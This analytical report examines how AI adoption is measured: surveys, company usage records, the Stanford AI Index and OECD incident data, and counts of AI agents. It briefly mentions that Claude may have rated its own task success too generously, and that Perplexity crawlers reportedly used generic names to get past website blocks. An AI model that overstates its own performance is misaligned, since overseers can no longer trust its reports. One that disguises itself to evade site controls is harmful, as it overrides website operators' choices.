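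The Census Bureau includes firms with fewer than ten employees, but this probably makes little difference to a comparison with Europe. In Willison's October 2026 averages, the AI use rate was 23.3% for American firms with one to four employees and 22.1% for those with 10 to 19. Differences in the surveys' questions and dates are a bigger problem for the comparison.

### Surveys of people who are already interested

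Some of the highest figures come from unusual groups. In August 2026, Goldman Sachs surveyed 2,473 former participants in its training programme for small businesses. It found that 86% used AI, though only 15% of those surveyed had fully integrated it into their core operations, according to The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026). In the Census Bureau's data, between 21 and 24% of firms with fewer than 50 employees used AI. People who join a business training programme are probably keener than average to try new tools, and The Tribune notes that the results reflect only the businesses surveyed.

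Payment records don't depend on what a survey respondent means by "use". Ramp's *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption* (2026) puts adoption at 46.6% of businesses in January 2026, when the Census Bureau's rate was about 18 or 19%. Ramp provides payment cards and expense software, so its data cover only businesses that chose its products. Ramp was right that the old Census question missed a lot of AI use, but the newer, broader question still gives less than half of Ramp's rate.

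People who cite Ramp's data can leave out its limits. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reported, based on Ramp's spending data, that "more than half of all businesses" were using AI in September 2026. The Census Bureau's rate that month was about 24%.

Payments are also an imperfect measure of use, because a firm can pay for subscriptions that nobody opens or use AI without paying. In the Goldman Sachs survey, 73% of owners who used AI either used only free tools or spent less than $100 a month, according to The Tribune's *AI adoption rises sharply among US small businesses* (2026).

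### Microsoft's estimates for countries

Usage records have a big advantage over surveys because they don't rely on people to remember or define what they did. The broadest are in Microsoft's AI diffusion reports, which estimate the share of people aged 15 to 64 in each country who used a generative AI product during a given period.

Microsoft starts with anonymised activity reports sent automatically by over a billion Windows devices (telemetry), according to Campus Technology's *AI Adoption Is Surging, but Infrastructure and Language Gaps Persist* (2026). It then adjusts for people who use other devices and scales the result up to each country's working-age population. Where Microsoft has too little data for a country, it uses a regional average. Our World in Data warns in *Estimated share of working-age population using selected generative AI tools* (2026) that coverage is particularly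 limited in Russia, Iran and parts of China.

Microsoft's *The state of global AI diffusion in 2026* (2026) gives a world AI diffusion rate of 17.8% for the first quarter of the year, up from 16.3%. The United Arab Emirates came first with 70.1%, and the United States rose from 24th to 21st with 31.3%. The rate was 27.5% in developed countries and 15.4% in developing ones, according to The Star's *AI use surges globally but rich-poor divide widens, Microsoft says* (2026).

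The adjustment for other devices matters most in countries where few people own a Windows computer. If 20% of a country's working-age people own one and 40% of those owners use AI, they make up 8% of the working-age population. If everyone else uses AI at a tenth of the owners' rate, mostly on phones, the national rate is about 11%. If everyone else uses it at half the owners' rate, the national rate is 24%. The telemetry would be the same in both cases, so the adjustment would determine whether the country looked like an average developing country or an average rich one.

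Microsoft counts only selected websites and apps, so it leaves out AI features inside other software, including those in office programs, which are a large part of Microsoft's own AI business. Microsoft calls its measure the strongest available for comparing countries and expects to add other measures.

### Anthropic's counts of conversations

Anthropic's Economic Index describes how people use Claude, the company's family of models. The June 2026 edition (Anthropic, 2026) draws on chats, sessions in the company's Cowork product and traffic through its own programming interface, which developers use to build Claude into their products. The index counts conversations and requests, so a person who uses Claude all day has much more weight in the data than someone who uses it once a week.

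An online service usually infers a user's country from the internet connection, which puts someone who connects through another country in the wrong place. Anthropic then adjusts for population. Anthropic's *Economic Research* describes an index that compares a country's share of Claude use with its share of the world's working-age population:

usage index = share of Claude use ÷ share of working-age population

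Anthropic's index divides a country's share of Claude use by its share of population, so a country with 2% of the population and 4% of the use scores 2. In the September 2025 edition, Singapore scored 4.6, Canada 2.9 and India 0.27. India's large population still gave it the second-largest share of total use, after the United States, which had 21.6%.

The index shows only relative use. If everyone doubled their use of Claude, no country's score would change. A country can also score low because its people prefer another company's chatbot. Use has become slightly more concentrated, according to the marketing news site PPC Land. The 20 countries with the highest use per person accounted for 48% of population-adjusted use in February 2026, up from 45% three months earlier.

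These figures exclude use of Claude through another company's cloud service, because that use does not go through Anthropic's own API. They also exclude anything that happens after a conversation ends, which is why Anthropic began surveying its users in April 2026.

### OpenAI's counts of messages

OpenAI regularly publishes data on ChatGPT use under the name Signals. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) explains that the data cover only individual plans, both free and paid. They exclude OpenAI's company plans and products that other companies build on its models. Results by age rely on the ages users report, and OpenAI's *How the world is putting ChatGPT to work* has complete age estimates for 111 countries. That analysis reports shares of messages, so, like Anthropic's figures, it gives more weight to heavy users.

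The best-known result is that 73% of ChatGPT conversations in June 2025 had nothing to do with work, up from 53% a year earlier, according to Tech.co's *73% of ChatGPT Uses Are Non-Work Related, OpenAI Study Finds*. The result comes from a study of 1.5 million conversations, which OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* describes.

The work share of conversations could have fallen because employers bought business plans, which the study doesn't cover, so the fall doesn't show that people were turning away from ChatGPT at work. If 47 of every 100 conversations in June 2024 were for work, and employers then moved 27 of those to business plans, work would make up 20 of the remaining 73. That is 27%, the same share as in June 2025, even though nobody had changed what they used ChatGPT for. Personal use also grew quickly that year, so business plans can't explain the whole shift, but outsiders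 can't tell how much of it they explain. OpenAI's *2026Q1 update* (2026) reports that the balance between work and personal use on consumer accounts then continued in line with past trends.

The three sets of records measure different things:

| Publisher | Data | Unit | Main omission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Windows devices, adjusted for others | People aged 15–64 | AI inside other software |
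| Anthropic | Chats, Cowork and its own programming interface | Conversations and requests | Claude through other companies' clouds |
| OpenAI | Individual ChatGPT plans | Mostly messages or conversations | Business plans and outside products |

### Who checks the companies' figures

All three publishers sell AI and benefit if customers and investors believe that everyone else is adopting it. Microsoft called AI "the fastest-adopted technology in human history" in one of its reports. That interest doesn't mean the numbers are false. Microsoft ranked its home country 24th, and OpenAI published a result that made ChatGPT look less useful to business than many people had assumed. But the companies choose which measures to publish, when to change them and which customers to leave out.

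Outside researchers can download aggregate data from Anthropic and OpenAI and repeat some of the analysis. This would catch arithmetic mistakes, but not problems with how the companies selected or labelled the conversations. For its January 2026 edition, Anthropic asked Claude to classify anonymised transcripts and assess how successful it had been at each task. Claude may have rated its own work too generously, and outside researchers can't check this without the transcripts.

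OpenAI came closest to outside scrutiny when it wrote its 2025 study with the Harvard economist David Deming, who also helps run the Real-Time Population Survey. Such collaboration gives an independent researcher some influence over the methods, but it is a weaker check than an audit in which someone with no stake in the result draws a fresh sample.

### A survey and a usage record for the same country

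Surveys and company usage records can give very different estimates of AI use in the United States. In the Real-Time Population Survey of November 2025, about 50% of people used generative AI outside work. The *AI Index* reports a US rate of 28.3%, which ranks 24th and appears to be Microsoft's estimate for the second half of 2025. The survey's rate is about three quarters higher, which could mean that Microsoft missed more than four in ten American users or that the survey overstated use.

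Some of the difference comes from definitions. A survey respondent may count an AI feature in a search engine or photo app, but Microsoft counts only selected sites and apps. Windows telemetry also misses people who use ChatGPT only on a phone, so Microsoft has to estimate their number. People who agree to answer survey questions about technology may be more likely to use it, and some may exaggerate their use.

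People who tried AI once and gave up probably explain little. Allen reports the survey's frequency figures only for use at work. 41% of workers used generative AI for their jobs, and most of them (35% of all workers) had done so in the previous week.

For the United States, the survey probably gives a more accurate estimate of how many people use generative AI in any form, because Microsoft excludes some kinds of use by design. Microsoft's figures are more useful for comparing countries, as long as they miss a similar proportion of users in each. That assumption is reasonable when comparing Denmark with Sweden, but much weaker when comparing the United States with a country where most people go online by phone.

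### Employees who don't tell the boss

Employees often use AI at work without their managers' knowledge or approval. Two of the surveys together give a rough idea of how common this is.

In the Real-Time Population Survey, 41% of workers used generative AI for their jobs, but Bonney and colleagues estimate that firms that reported using AI employed 32% of workers. On those numbers, at least 9% of workers, more than a fifth of those who used generative AI for their jobs, were at firms that didn't report using AI. This gap couldn't exist if everyone answered accurately and meant the same thing by AI, since every worker who used it for their job would then be at a firm that reported using it.

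This estimate is fragile. The Census Bureau asks only about the last two weeks, and using the 35% of workers who had used generative AI in the previous week as the comparison cuts the gap to three points. A survey of individuals can also include government staff and self-employed people, whereas Bonney and colleagues cover only businesses with employees. Some firms may also know that their staff use chatbots but not count this as use by the business.

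Other evidence supports this, at least for small firms. MHL News' *Half of Small Business Workers Use AI* reports a survey for the US Chamber of Commerce Foundation in which half of workers at small businesses said they use AI at work. In the Census Bureau's October 2026 data, no group of firms with fewer than 250 employees had an AI use rate above 34%. In the Foundation's survey, 19% of workers said adoption had come mostly from employees trying tools on their own, and only 11% said it had come from the organisation.

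Allen doubts that undeclared use is still a major reason surveys disagree, because executives now report such high adoption. But an executive can know that the marketing department has bought an AI tool without knowing that the accountants paste invoices into a free chatbot.

### AI inside other products, and business customers

Many people use AI without opening a chatbot, for instance when accounting software sorts their expenses. Surveys record this only if respondents recognise it as AI. In a Goldman Sachs survey that asked about it directly, 54% of small-business owners who used AI said they used features in their existing software, and 86% said they used chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A count of chatbot users would therefore have missed at most 14% of the AI users in this group, but much more of what they did with AI. The survey also can't include owners who didn't realise their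 software contained AI.

Business customers are a larger gap in the usage records. If a bank buys ChatGPT for 50,000 employees, none of them appears in OpenAI's Signals through that plan. Anthropic publishes data on requests made through its API, but a single API customer may be serving a million people or running one program overnight. Ramp can tell that a firm has paid an AI company, but not how many of its staff use the product.

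### Why downloads don't measure use

AI companies' usage records omit open-weight models that people run on their own servers, because the developer receives no record of that use. They also omit models that AI companies run only for their own staff. Surveys can still include self-hosted models, because a law firm that runs one should answer yes when the Census Bureau asks whether it uses AI. But the headline rate doesn't distinguish that firm from one that uses ChatGPT.

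The number of downloads on Hugging Face, the obvious substitute, doesn't reliably measure use because one download can represent almost any amount of it. A hospital might download a model once and make it available to 5,000 employees for two years, while a software company's automated test might download the same model 1,000 times in a month without anyone ever reading the output.

Copying makes a model's download count even less informative. After one download, an organisation can keep the files on its own network and install them on as many machines as it likes. People can also get the same model from another website, or download a compressed or modified version that is counted separately. A running total also doesn't fall when people delete a model or stop using it.

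Downloads can suggest which models developers are trying. If one family of models suddenly gets far more downloads than another, and no automated system explains the surge, interest has probably shifted. Estimating the number of users from downloads would require knowing how many downloads lead to a working system and how many people use each system. Both could differ by factors of thousands between a student's laptop and a hospital.

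Chip data don't solve this problem either, because counts of chip owners don't identify who rents the machines. Estimates of AI chip sales also leave out ordinary laptops, which can run smaller models.

### Military and intelligence use

Business surveys exclude armed forces and intelligence agencies because they aren't businesses. A defence contractor could be in the Census Bureau's sample, but its answer would show only that it had used AI, not what for. Surveys of individuals may reach soldiers and officials, but people in secret work may not be free to answer truthfully, and a sample of 5,000 or 6,000 would include too few of them to support conclusions about their employers.

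Company usage records are even less useful for measuring government use. OpenAI's data on individual plans exclude government contracts, and computers on classified networks with no internet connection can't send telemetry to Microsoft. An agency that runs an open-weight model on such a network may have added only one download to a public total, or none if a contractor delivered the files.

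## How the AI Index and the OECD observatory combine other people's data

Governments, companies and journalists often take their figures on AI from the Stanford AI Index or the OECD's observatory, OECD.AI. Most of the data in these compilations come from companies, governments, news services and other researchers, so a reader has to trust both the original measurement and the compilers' description of it.

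### What goes into the AI Index

Seven organisations supplied data for Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (2026). All seven sets of data have gaps:

| Supplier | Subject | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Notable models, computing capacity | Models that staff haven't found or don't consider notable |
| McKinsey | Business use of AI | Firms that didn't answer |
| Quid | Investment in AI companies | Government funds, undisclosed deals |
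| LinkedIn | Skills, hiring and migration | People without profiles, mainland China |
| Lightcast | Job advertisements | Jobs that nobody advertises online |
| Zeki | AI researchers and developers | China and all but 21 other countries |
| GitHub | Open-source projects | Private projects |

Coverage is thinnest for China and for poorer countries. LinkedIn's figures cover 48 countries and territories, only one of them in Africa, and Zeki's cover no African countries. According to the AI Index, Switzerland and Singapore "lead the world" in AI researchers and developers per person. If that ranking uses Zeki's data, as the appendix suggests, it compares only 21 countries.

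Zeki's method may also affect the claim that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States fell by 80% in the last year. Zeki follows people through their public career profiles. When someone's profile has a gap, it assumes they still live where they last said they did. A researcher who moved to California in late 2025 but hasn't updated her profile would still count as living abroad. Zeki smooths its trends over 12 months, but smoothing can't add moves that nobody has reported yet, so part of the latest fall could disappear as people update their profiles.

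The AI Index's staff also analyze some data themselves. They search a database of over 260 million publications for AI research and a European Patent Office database for AI patents. When they report benchmark scores, they assume that the scores companies publish are accurate.

The AI Index's estimates of carbon emissions combine several uncertain inputs into one precise-looking number. It puts the emissions from training Grok 4 at 72,816 tons of CO₂ equivalent. For such estimates, staff multiply the number of chips by the training time, using figures from Epoch AI or the developer, and enter the result in an online calculator. For newer chips such as the H100, they substitute the older A100, which has a little over half the maximum power draw. They also choose the local electricity supply based on where the developer's team is. For xAI, that would mean California, although its Colossus data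 centre is in Tennessee and has used gas turbines on site. Staff checked the calculator against published emissions for other models, but this method isn't accurate enough to justify five significant figures.

### The count of notable models

The AI Index credits the United States with 59 notable models in 2025, China with 35 and South Korea with eight. The appendix doesn't cover this count, but footnotes in the chapter explain it. The data are a snapshot of Epoch AI's database from 22 April 2026. A model belongs to a country if at least one author of the paper introducing it works at an institution there, so a model with authors at American and Chinese institutions counts for both countries.

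This seems to have happened a few times, because the eight places in the AI Index's chart have 107 models between them, but its breakdown by type of developer has only 102. The difference matters little for the United States or China, but it could matter a lot for Britain, France, Canada, Singapore and Hong Kong. Each of those has one model, so its total would double if Epoch AI found another.

Stanford HAI reports that countries released fewer notable models in 2025 than in 2024. But it used a snapshot of Epoch AI's data taken less than four months after the end of 2025, and Epoch AI adds some models late. Because of these late additions, the AI Index warns that its totals may not match those in the previous edition. Comparing both years within one snapshot avoids that mismatch, though the latest year is probably still less complete.

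These caveats are easy to find in the chapter, which says that the data are not a census. The list of top takeaways at the front is less precise. It states that industry produced over 90% of "notable frontier models", whereas the chapter's figure is 91% of notable models. Adding "frontier" changes the claim, because Epoch AI classes far fewer models as frontier than as notable. Industry probably produced at least as large a share of the frontier models, but the chapter's figure doesn't measure that.

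### How 88% of respondents became 88% of organisations

McKinsey's 88% figure for AI adoption is a share of survey respondents, but the AI Index and a news report present it as a share of organisations. McKinsey surveyed 1,993 people in 105 countries between 25 June and 29 July 2025, and its *AI at work but not at scale* gives 88% as the share who reported that their organisations used AI. Stanford HAI's *Economy* (2026), the relevant chapter of the AI Index, changes this to "88% of surveyed organizations". The top takeaways say only that "organizational adoption" reached 88%. Bloomberg Law's *AI Business Boom Includes Performance Woes, Stanford Index Shows* (2026) gives the figure as "About 88% of organizations".

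Most of the loss of context happened within the AI Index, whose takeaways no longer mention a survey. The appendix still explains that 38% of respondents worked for organisations with annual revenue above $1 billion, though very few of the world's firms are that large. A journalist who read only the takeaways could not tell that large firms were overrepresented.

McKinsey weighted the answers by each country's share of world GDP. If a country had 10% of world GDP but supplied 20% of the respondents, each of its answers would count half as much. This keeps countries with many respondents from dominating the result, but it doesn't correct for the number of large firms or for people with an interest in AI being more willing to answer.

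In the same McKinsey article, only 7% of respondents reported that AI was fully scaled across their organisations. This is at least as informative as the 88%, but it isn't among the AI Index's takeaways. The 88% figure is also becoming less useful because it has little room left to rise. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (2026) reports that it was still nearly nine in ten in the next survey. The share who said AI was scaling across their organisations rose from 38% to 44%, so a reader tracking only the headline figure would have missed most of the year's change.

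The same result can also appear as two different percentages when the denominator changes. Bloomberg Law quotes the AI Index as reporting that 79% of organisations that used AI regularly used generative AI. The Economy chapter puts generative AI use at 70% of organisations. These figures agree if the 79% applies only to the 88% of organisations that used AI, because 79% of 88% is about 70%. Quoting the 79% without that restriction would overstate generative AI use by nine points.

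### A caveat that survived and an error that spread

The AI Index handles one of its investment figures better, by including a caveat in the same sentence. It reports in its takeaways that private AI investment in the United States was over 23 times as high as in China in 2025, but that private investment probably understates China's total spending. The caveat matters because Chinese government funds put an estimated $184 billion into AI companies between 2000 and 2023, according to Stanford HAI. Quid's total for private investment in China since 2013 is only $131.8 billion. Adding the two would reduce the American lead since 2013 from 5.7 times to about 2.4 times. The periods don't match, and the sum leaves out any American government spending, so the second ratio is only a rough guide.

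The AI Index also gives two different figures for AI use in the United Arab Emirates, 64% in the top takeaways and 54% in the Economy chapter. The higher figure is probably right. Microsoft, the likely source, estimated 70.1% for early 2026, and a rise from 54% to that level would be implausibly fast. Stanford's article summarising the AI Index repeated the 54%, so a reader who sees it in both places could mistake the repetition for confirmation.

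The online databases behind the AI Index can correct mistakes more quickly than the Index itself can. Epoch AI, for example, could fix its double count of Oracle's chips on its own website, but anyone who had already copied the old total into a report would have had to notice the correction and publish their own.

### The parts of the OECD observatory

Unlike the AI Index, OECD.AI gets some of its data directly from governments. Officials help fill its database of national AI policies, so its contents depend on how diligently each government reports. Officials know their own policies well, but they have a reason to make their country look active. A long list shows which policies a government has announced, but not whether it funded or enforced them. A short list could mean that a country has done little or that nobody there has kept the entries up to date.

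The OECD also studies where customers can rent AI computing from public cloud providers. This helps a government find out whether its companies and universities can rent AI chips within its borders, but it doesn't measure how much computing the country has. Two countries could each have a cloud data centre with AI chips, one with 500 of them and the other with 50,000. A count of public cloud services also excludes private clusters, such as those AI companies build for their own use.

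The third part, the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, relies on the press instead of governments. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* defines an AI incident as an event in which an AI system leads to actual harm, such as injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of certain rights or damage to property. A hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to such harm.

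### How software turns news into incidents

The news comes from Event Registry, a commercial service that groups articles about the same occurrence into an "event". Every day, the monitor's software checks about 1,000 events that Event Registry has tagged with topics such as machine learning or facial recognition. A small language model, GPT-4o mini, reads a summary of each event and discards those that seem unrelated to any harm. A larger model, GPT-4o, then classifies the rest as incidents, hazards or unrelated.

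The same models then classify each article. If most of the articles get a different label from the event, the event's label is changed to match theirs. Another model uses three articles from different outlets to write a title and summary and to fill in details such as the country and type of harm. Finally, the software compares the new summary with the ten most similar ones already in the monitor, and a model checks whether they describe the same event.

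Small classification errors could have a large effect, because most of the events are irrelevant. Suppose 10 of 1,000 events in a day are real incidents or hazards. If the models identified all 10 but wrongly accepted 1% of the other 990, they would add about 10 false ones and double the count. The comparison with individual articles should catch some of these mistakes, but the same models do both steps and may repeat them.

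The software can also count an event more than once. It collects articles for four days after an event, and OECD staff warn that later articles are likely to appear as a separate event. A lawsuit that returns to the news every few months could easily be counted several times, unless the final comparison detects the duplicates.

The OECD gives inconsistent figures for how much the monitor finds and reads. The methodology page gives two figures for the number of incidents or hazards the software identifies each day, about 10 and about 30. According to the same page, Event Registry processes over 150,000 articles a day, but OECD staff elsewhere describe 150,000 news sources and over a million stories a day.

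### 362 in a year and 435 in a month

Stanford HAI's *Responsible AI* (2026), another chapter of the AI Index, reports incident counts from two sources. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases that opened in 2020, recorded 362 incidents in 2025, or about 30 a month. The OECD monitor recorded 435 in January 2026, about 14 times that monthly average.

The chart in the AI Index leaves hazards out of the OECD's count, so they don't explain the difference. The Incident Database's definition is broader in one respect, since it accepts cases in which an AI system nearly caused harm, so on definitions alone the OECD's count might be expected to be lower.

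Most of the difference probably comes from how each group finds its cases. People submit reports to the Incident Database, and human editors decide whether AI played a large enough part, which limits how many cases they can add. According to Stanford HAI, this process produces better records but favours English-language media and incidents that attract a lot of attention. The OECD's software searches news in many languages and doesn't need an editor to approve each case, so it will find more minor incidents in countries that the Incident Database covers poorly, but it will also let in more mistakes and duplicates.

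Incident totals also depend on what counts as one incident. In March 2025, the Chinese actor Jin Dong spoke publicly about criminals who used deepfake videos of him to deceive his fans, mostly older women. The AI Index gives this wave of scams as an example of an incident. An editor could reasonably record the whole wave as one incident, while software that follows news events might record a new one each time the press reported a victim's story, and neither method would count the victims.

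The two totals therefore can't be added together or used to check each other. Dividing one by the other wouldn't give the Incident Database's coverage either, because nobody knows how many of the OECD's incidents the database's editors would have accepted.

### Hard drives on their way to Malaysia

The monitor's labels can be uncertain. In June 2025, for example, news outlets reported that Chinese engineers had carried hard drives full of training data to Malaysia, where they rented servers with advanced Nvidia chips to train their models. The OECD's *Chinese AI Firms Evade US Chip Ban by Training Models Abroad* labels this a hazard, so it would not count towards the incident totals in the AI Index.

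Of the eight articles in the entry, the models classified four as describing a hazard, two as describing an incident and two as background information. If they had classified one of the hazard articles as an incident, the vote between hazard and incident would have been tied at three each.

The models classified articles differently even when they described much the same facts. The explanation for one article is that no harm had occurred, but that evading export controls could lead to some. Another article's event was classified as an incident on the grounds that the engineers had broken the law. This stretches the OECD's definition, which covers breaches of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights. Export controls serve a different purpose, and US rules at the time allowed Chinese companies to rent chips abroad.

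Other details suggest that nobody checked the entry closely. The full title refers to "smuggled data", which makes the data sound illegal, although the US controls restricted the chips. The list of affected industries repeats "Real estate" many times. At least one of the eight headlines cites a *Wall Street Journal* report, and the other articles cover the same story, so they may add little independent evidence.

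The entry is still useful for learning about Chinese companies' use of foreign chips, because it collects the coverage in one place. But it gives little indication of how common the practice is, because there would be one entry whether the engineers carried one suitcase of drives or several companies did so every week.

### More harm, more use or more reporting?

The Incident Database's total rose from 233 in 2024 to 362 in 2025, an increase of 55%. The number of recorded incidents depends on three things:

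recorded incidents = amount of AI use × harmful incidents per use × share of incidents recorded

If AI use doubled and the share of incidents recorded stayed the same, the 55% increase would mean that incidents per use had fallen by 22%. If use and its dangers hadn't changed, a rise in the share recorded from 20% to 31% would have produced the same increase. Readers can't distinguish between these explanations from the count alone.

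The AI Incident Database's *Scalable AI Incident Classification* notes that reports could increase dramatically as more people use more AI systems, and considers using language models to help classify them. This would add another difficulty, since the database could then record more incidents simply because its staff could process more reports.

In November 2024, the OECD's monitor replaced the older machine-learning methods it had used to identify incidents. OECD staff are reclassifying the earlier events with the new method, which should make the series more consistent. Until they finish, part of any increase across that date could come from the change in method. Reclassifying also can't recover articles that Event Registry didn't collect or tag at the time.

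A survey of businesses by Stanford HAI and McKinsey gives some evidence that doesn't depend on the press. In both 2024 and 2025, 8% of organisations reported AI incidents. Among those, the share with three to five incidents rose from 30% to 50%, while the share with one or two fell from 42% to 29%. If those answers are accurate, incidents became more frequent at the affected organisations but no more widespread. The organisations might also have become better at noticing them. The survey excludes China, and it wouldn't capture scams against individuals, such as those involving Jin Dong.

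The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* sorts coverage into 14 themes, including child safety, cyberattacks and privacy, and tracks each theme's share of the total. This avoids part of the problem, because the shares wouldn't change if the press doubled its coverage of every kind of AI harm. But a theme's share can fall while its number of reports rises. A theme that went from 20 of 100 reports to 30 of 200 would drop from 20% to 15%.

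The increase in both databases is good evidence that the press reports more harm from AI than it used to. Much of the increase probably reflects the rapid growth in AI use, but neither database shows whether a typical use has become more or less dangerous.

### Why use a compilation at all?

The compilers are fairly open about the limits of their data. OECD staff say that the incidents in the monitor are probably only a subset of those that happen, and that the staff don't independently verify the news. Stanford HAI says that no standardised data exist for tracking fairness, privacy and explainability over time. But these statements mostly concern the data as a whole, and a reader who looks up a single figure may never see them.

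For many purposes a compilation is still the best place to start. Few readers would think to look up patents, investment and business surveys separately, and seeing them together can keep readers from drawing wrong conclusions. Someone who saw only the investment figures might wrongly assume that Americans were also the heaviest users of AI, when the same report ranks the United States 24th for adoption.

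Compilers can also keep a series going for years. The AI Index uses the Incident Database as its main source on incidents because the database's records are stable, even though the OECD finds far more incidents. This is reasonable for studying a trend, since a small count made in roughly the same way every year can be more useful than a large one whose method keeps changing, provided the share of incidents it misses doesn't change much.

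The OECD's official standing is most useful for definitions. Its member governments have agreed on what counts as an AI system, and its expert group has defined incidents and hazards. The AI Index's survey with McKinsey used the OECD's definition of an incident, which makes its results easier to compare with other work. The monitor's entries, however, are a language model's summaries of the news, and the OECD warns against reporting them as its official views or those of its members.

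OECD staff are developing a way for people to submit incidents directly, and they plan to add court rulings and regulators' decisions. Courts and regulators can demand documents from a company, so their decisions could confirm some of the incidents in the monitor and reveal others that never reached the press, although many would arrive years after the harm.

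## Counting AI agents

OECD member governments have agreed on what counts as an AI system, but researchers still define AI agents differently. Even with a shared definition, the number of agents would be unclear, because one product can run as thousands of copies at once and a copy can start others.

### One firm, four correct answers

Suppose a firm buys one agent product. Its departments configure it for 50 jobs, such as checking invoices or answering customers, each with its own instructions and access rights. Employees and automatic triggers start 4,000 sessions a day, and about 170 are running at any moment.

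| Unit | Number | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Agent products | 1 | Whose technology does the firm depend on? |
| Configured agents | 50 | How many sets of instructions and access rights does the firm have to manage? |
| Sessions a day | 4,000 | How often does the firm use agents? |
| Agents running at once | 170 | How many agents could be acting right now? |

The firm could truthfully claim to have one agent or 4,000. The number of sessions and the number running at once are linked by how long a session lasts:

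average number running at once = sessions per day × average length in hours ÷ 24

If 4,000 sessions a day each last an hour, an average of about 170 agents (4,000 ÷ 24) are running at any moment. The average falls to about 83 if sessions last half an hour. If the hour-long sessions all took place in an eight-hour working day, about 500 agents would be running during those hours and none the rest of the time. The count also depends on whether it includes helper agents, since it would rise to 850 if each of the 170 agents started four others.

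*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice (update from Anthropic)* reports that the longest uninterrupted runs of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 in three months. If all sessions had grown in that proportion, the number running at once would have risen by about 80% without anyone starting more of them. The finding covers only the longest runs, so the real effect was probably smaller.

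### Thirty products

Academic researchers have counted products. Casper, Bailey and colleagues (2025) described *The AI Agent Index* as the first public database of deployed agents. Its successor, *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), covers fewer systems in more detail.

Staufer and colleagues used language models to find 95 candidates, 30 of which met their criteria for inclusion at the end of 2025. An agent had to work with little supervision, use tools at least three times in a row without step-by-step instructions, change things outside the conversation and adapt to new tasks. It also had to be a general-purpose product that the public could use without programming, and to have either substantial public interest, such as 10,000 searches, or a large or prominent developer.

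These tests deliberately keep the list short. AIAgentsList.com has over 600 systems and products, so even the number of products can differ by a factor of 20 between lists.

The index is most useful as a record of what developers disclose. Staufer and colleagues looked for 45 pieces of information about each product, 1,350 in all, and found nothing for 227 (17%). They found nothing for 135 of the 240 pieces about safety (56%). They also asked the companies for corrections, but only four of the 30 sent substantive comments.

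It gives much less information about how far agents have spread. ChatGPT Agent is one entry whether OpenAI runs a thousand copies or a million. Microsoft Copilot Studio is also one entry, although customers use it to build their own agents. The tests for inclusion also exclude agents that companies use only internally and those that can only write code, such as GitHub Copilot, even though programming is one of the main uses of agents.

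### Tools that agents can use

Other researchers count the tools that developers publish for agents. Many of these tools use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic released in November 2024 for connecting AI systems to outside software and data. An MCP server is a small program that offers one or more tools, such as one that reads a calendar or sends an email.

*How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) searched the code-sharing site GitHub and the directory Smithery and found 73,338 possible servers. A language model then removed documentation, unrelated code and servers without clearly described tools, leaving 19,388 servers with 177,436 tools.

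To estimate use, Stein collected download figures from the two main sites for JavaScript and Python packages. Only 3,854 of the servers (20%) had download figures, which totaled 78 million. As with open-weight models, one download can represent almost any amount of use, and someone who switches on a ready-made connector in Claude's chatbot adds no download. Stein therefore uses downloads to study shares and trends, not to count use.

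Downloads, though a rough measure, are distributed very differently from tools. Servers published by established companies such as PayPal and Google have under 5% of the tools but 58% of the downloads. Tools that let an agent change something, rather than read or analyse it, rose from 27% of downloads in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026.

The downloads probably overrepresent software developers. Tools for software and other IT work account for 90% of them, compared with 80% of uses recorded by Smithery. Location data are even more limited, because they come only from the Python site, which mainly serves Western users. About half the downloads came from the United States. Stein puts China's share at about 5% in the summary and 11% in a comparison with other studies, perhaps because the comparison covers every type of tool, while the location analysis covers only servers with tools for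 taking action.

Published tools can still give early warning of what agents will be able to do. Stein found an unofficial Google Calendar server from December 2024, months before Anthropic and OpenAI added calendar tools to their own chatbots. The UK's financial authorities took part in a trial that used the same method to track payment and trading tools.

*A Two-Dimensional Study of the Model Context Protocol* (Chidambaram, Dalle Lucca Tosi and Cabot, 2026) found 33,319 GitHub repositories (project folders) related to MCP, almost half of them from a second wave of growth. That total isn't directly comparable with Stein's because Stein's covers an earlier period and includes only verified servers.

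Most of this research is about servers, as *Understanding the Hierarchical Structure and Functional Landscape of the Model Context Protocol* (2026) notes. Applications that use the servers are closer to agents, and *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (Majeed, Mahmoud and Nadi, 2026) found 1,723 of them on GitHub. Developers have no common name for the files that connect an application to its servers, which probably makes these applications harder to find automatically.

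A random sample would be a sounder basis for generalising. *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (2026) draws 400 servers at random and includes the result for each, so others can repeat the count. But even a complete list of servers wouldn't show how many agents there are, because thousands of agents can use the same server and one agent can use many. Staufer and colleagues found MCP support in only 20 of their 30 products.

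### Agents among website visitors

Website operators can count automated visits, usually by the name a visiting program gives and its internet address. This works well only when agents identify themselves. Staufer and colleagues found that seven of the 30 products they studied publish stable names and address ranges that a website can check. Six give names like the Chrome browser's and connect from home or local addresses, so their visits look like a person's.

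Published names don't guarantee a full count either. Perplexity, which makes an AI search engine and the Comet browser agent, publishes names for its programs. But Cloudflare, which provides security and other services to websites, documented undeclared Perplexity crawlers that used generic names to get around blocks.

A count of recognised agents is therefore likely to be too low, and it could rise simply because more developers started identifying their products. It also measures website visits, and an agent that compares flights might open 50 pages while one that updates a company's customer database might never visit a public website.

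### What usage records and surveys add

AI developers can see sessions that leave no trace on the public internet. Anthropic analysed about 400,000 interactive Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. That is about 1.7 sessions per person in up to seven months. Regular users would have far more, so the 400,000 sessions are probably a sample and not the total. The study is also a poor guide to agents that other software starts automatically, because it covers interactive sessions.

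Surveys can show how many people use agents if they have separate questions about agents and chatbots. Anthropic's *Coding agents in the social sciences* (2026) reports that 81% of 1,260 surveyed social scientists had tried chatbots in their research, but only 20% had adopted coding agents. A single question about "AI" could have made agents look about four times as common in this group as they were.

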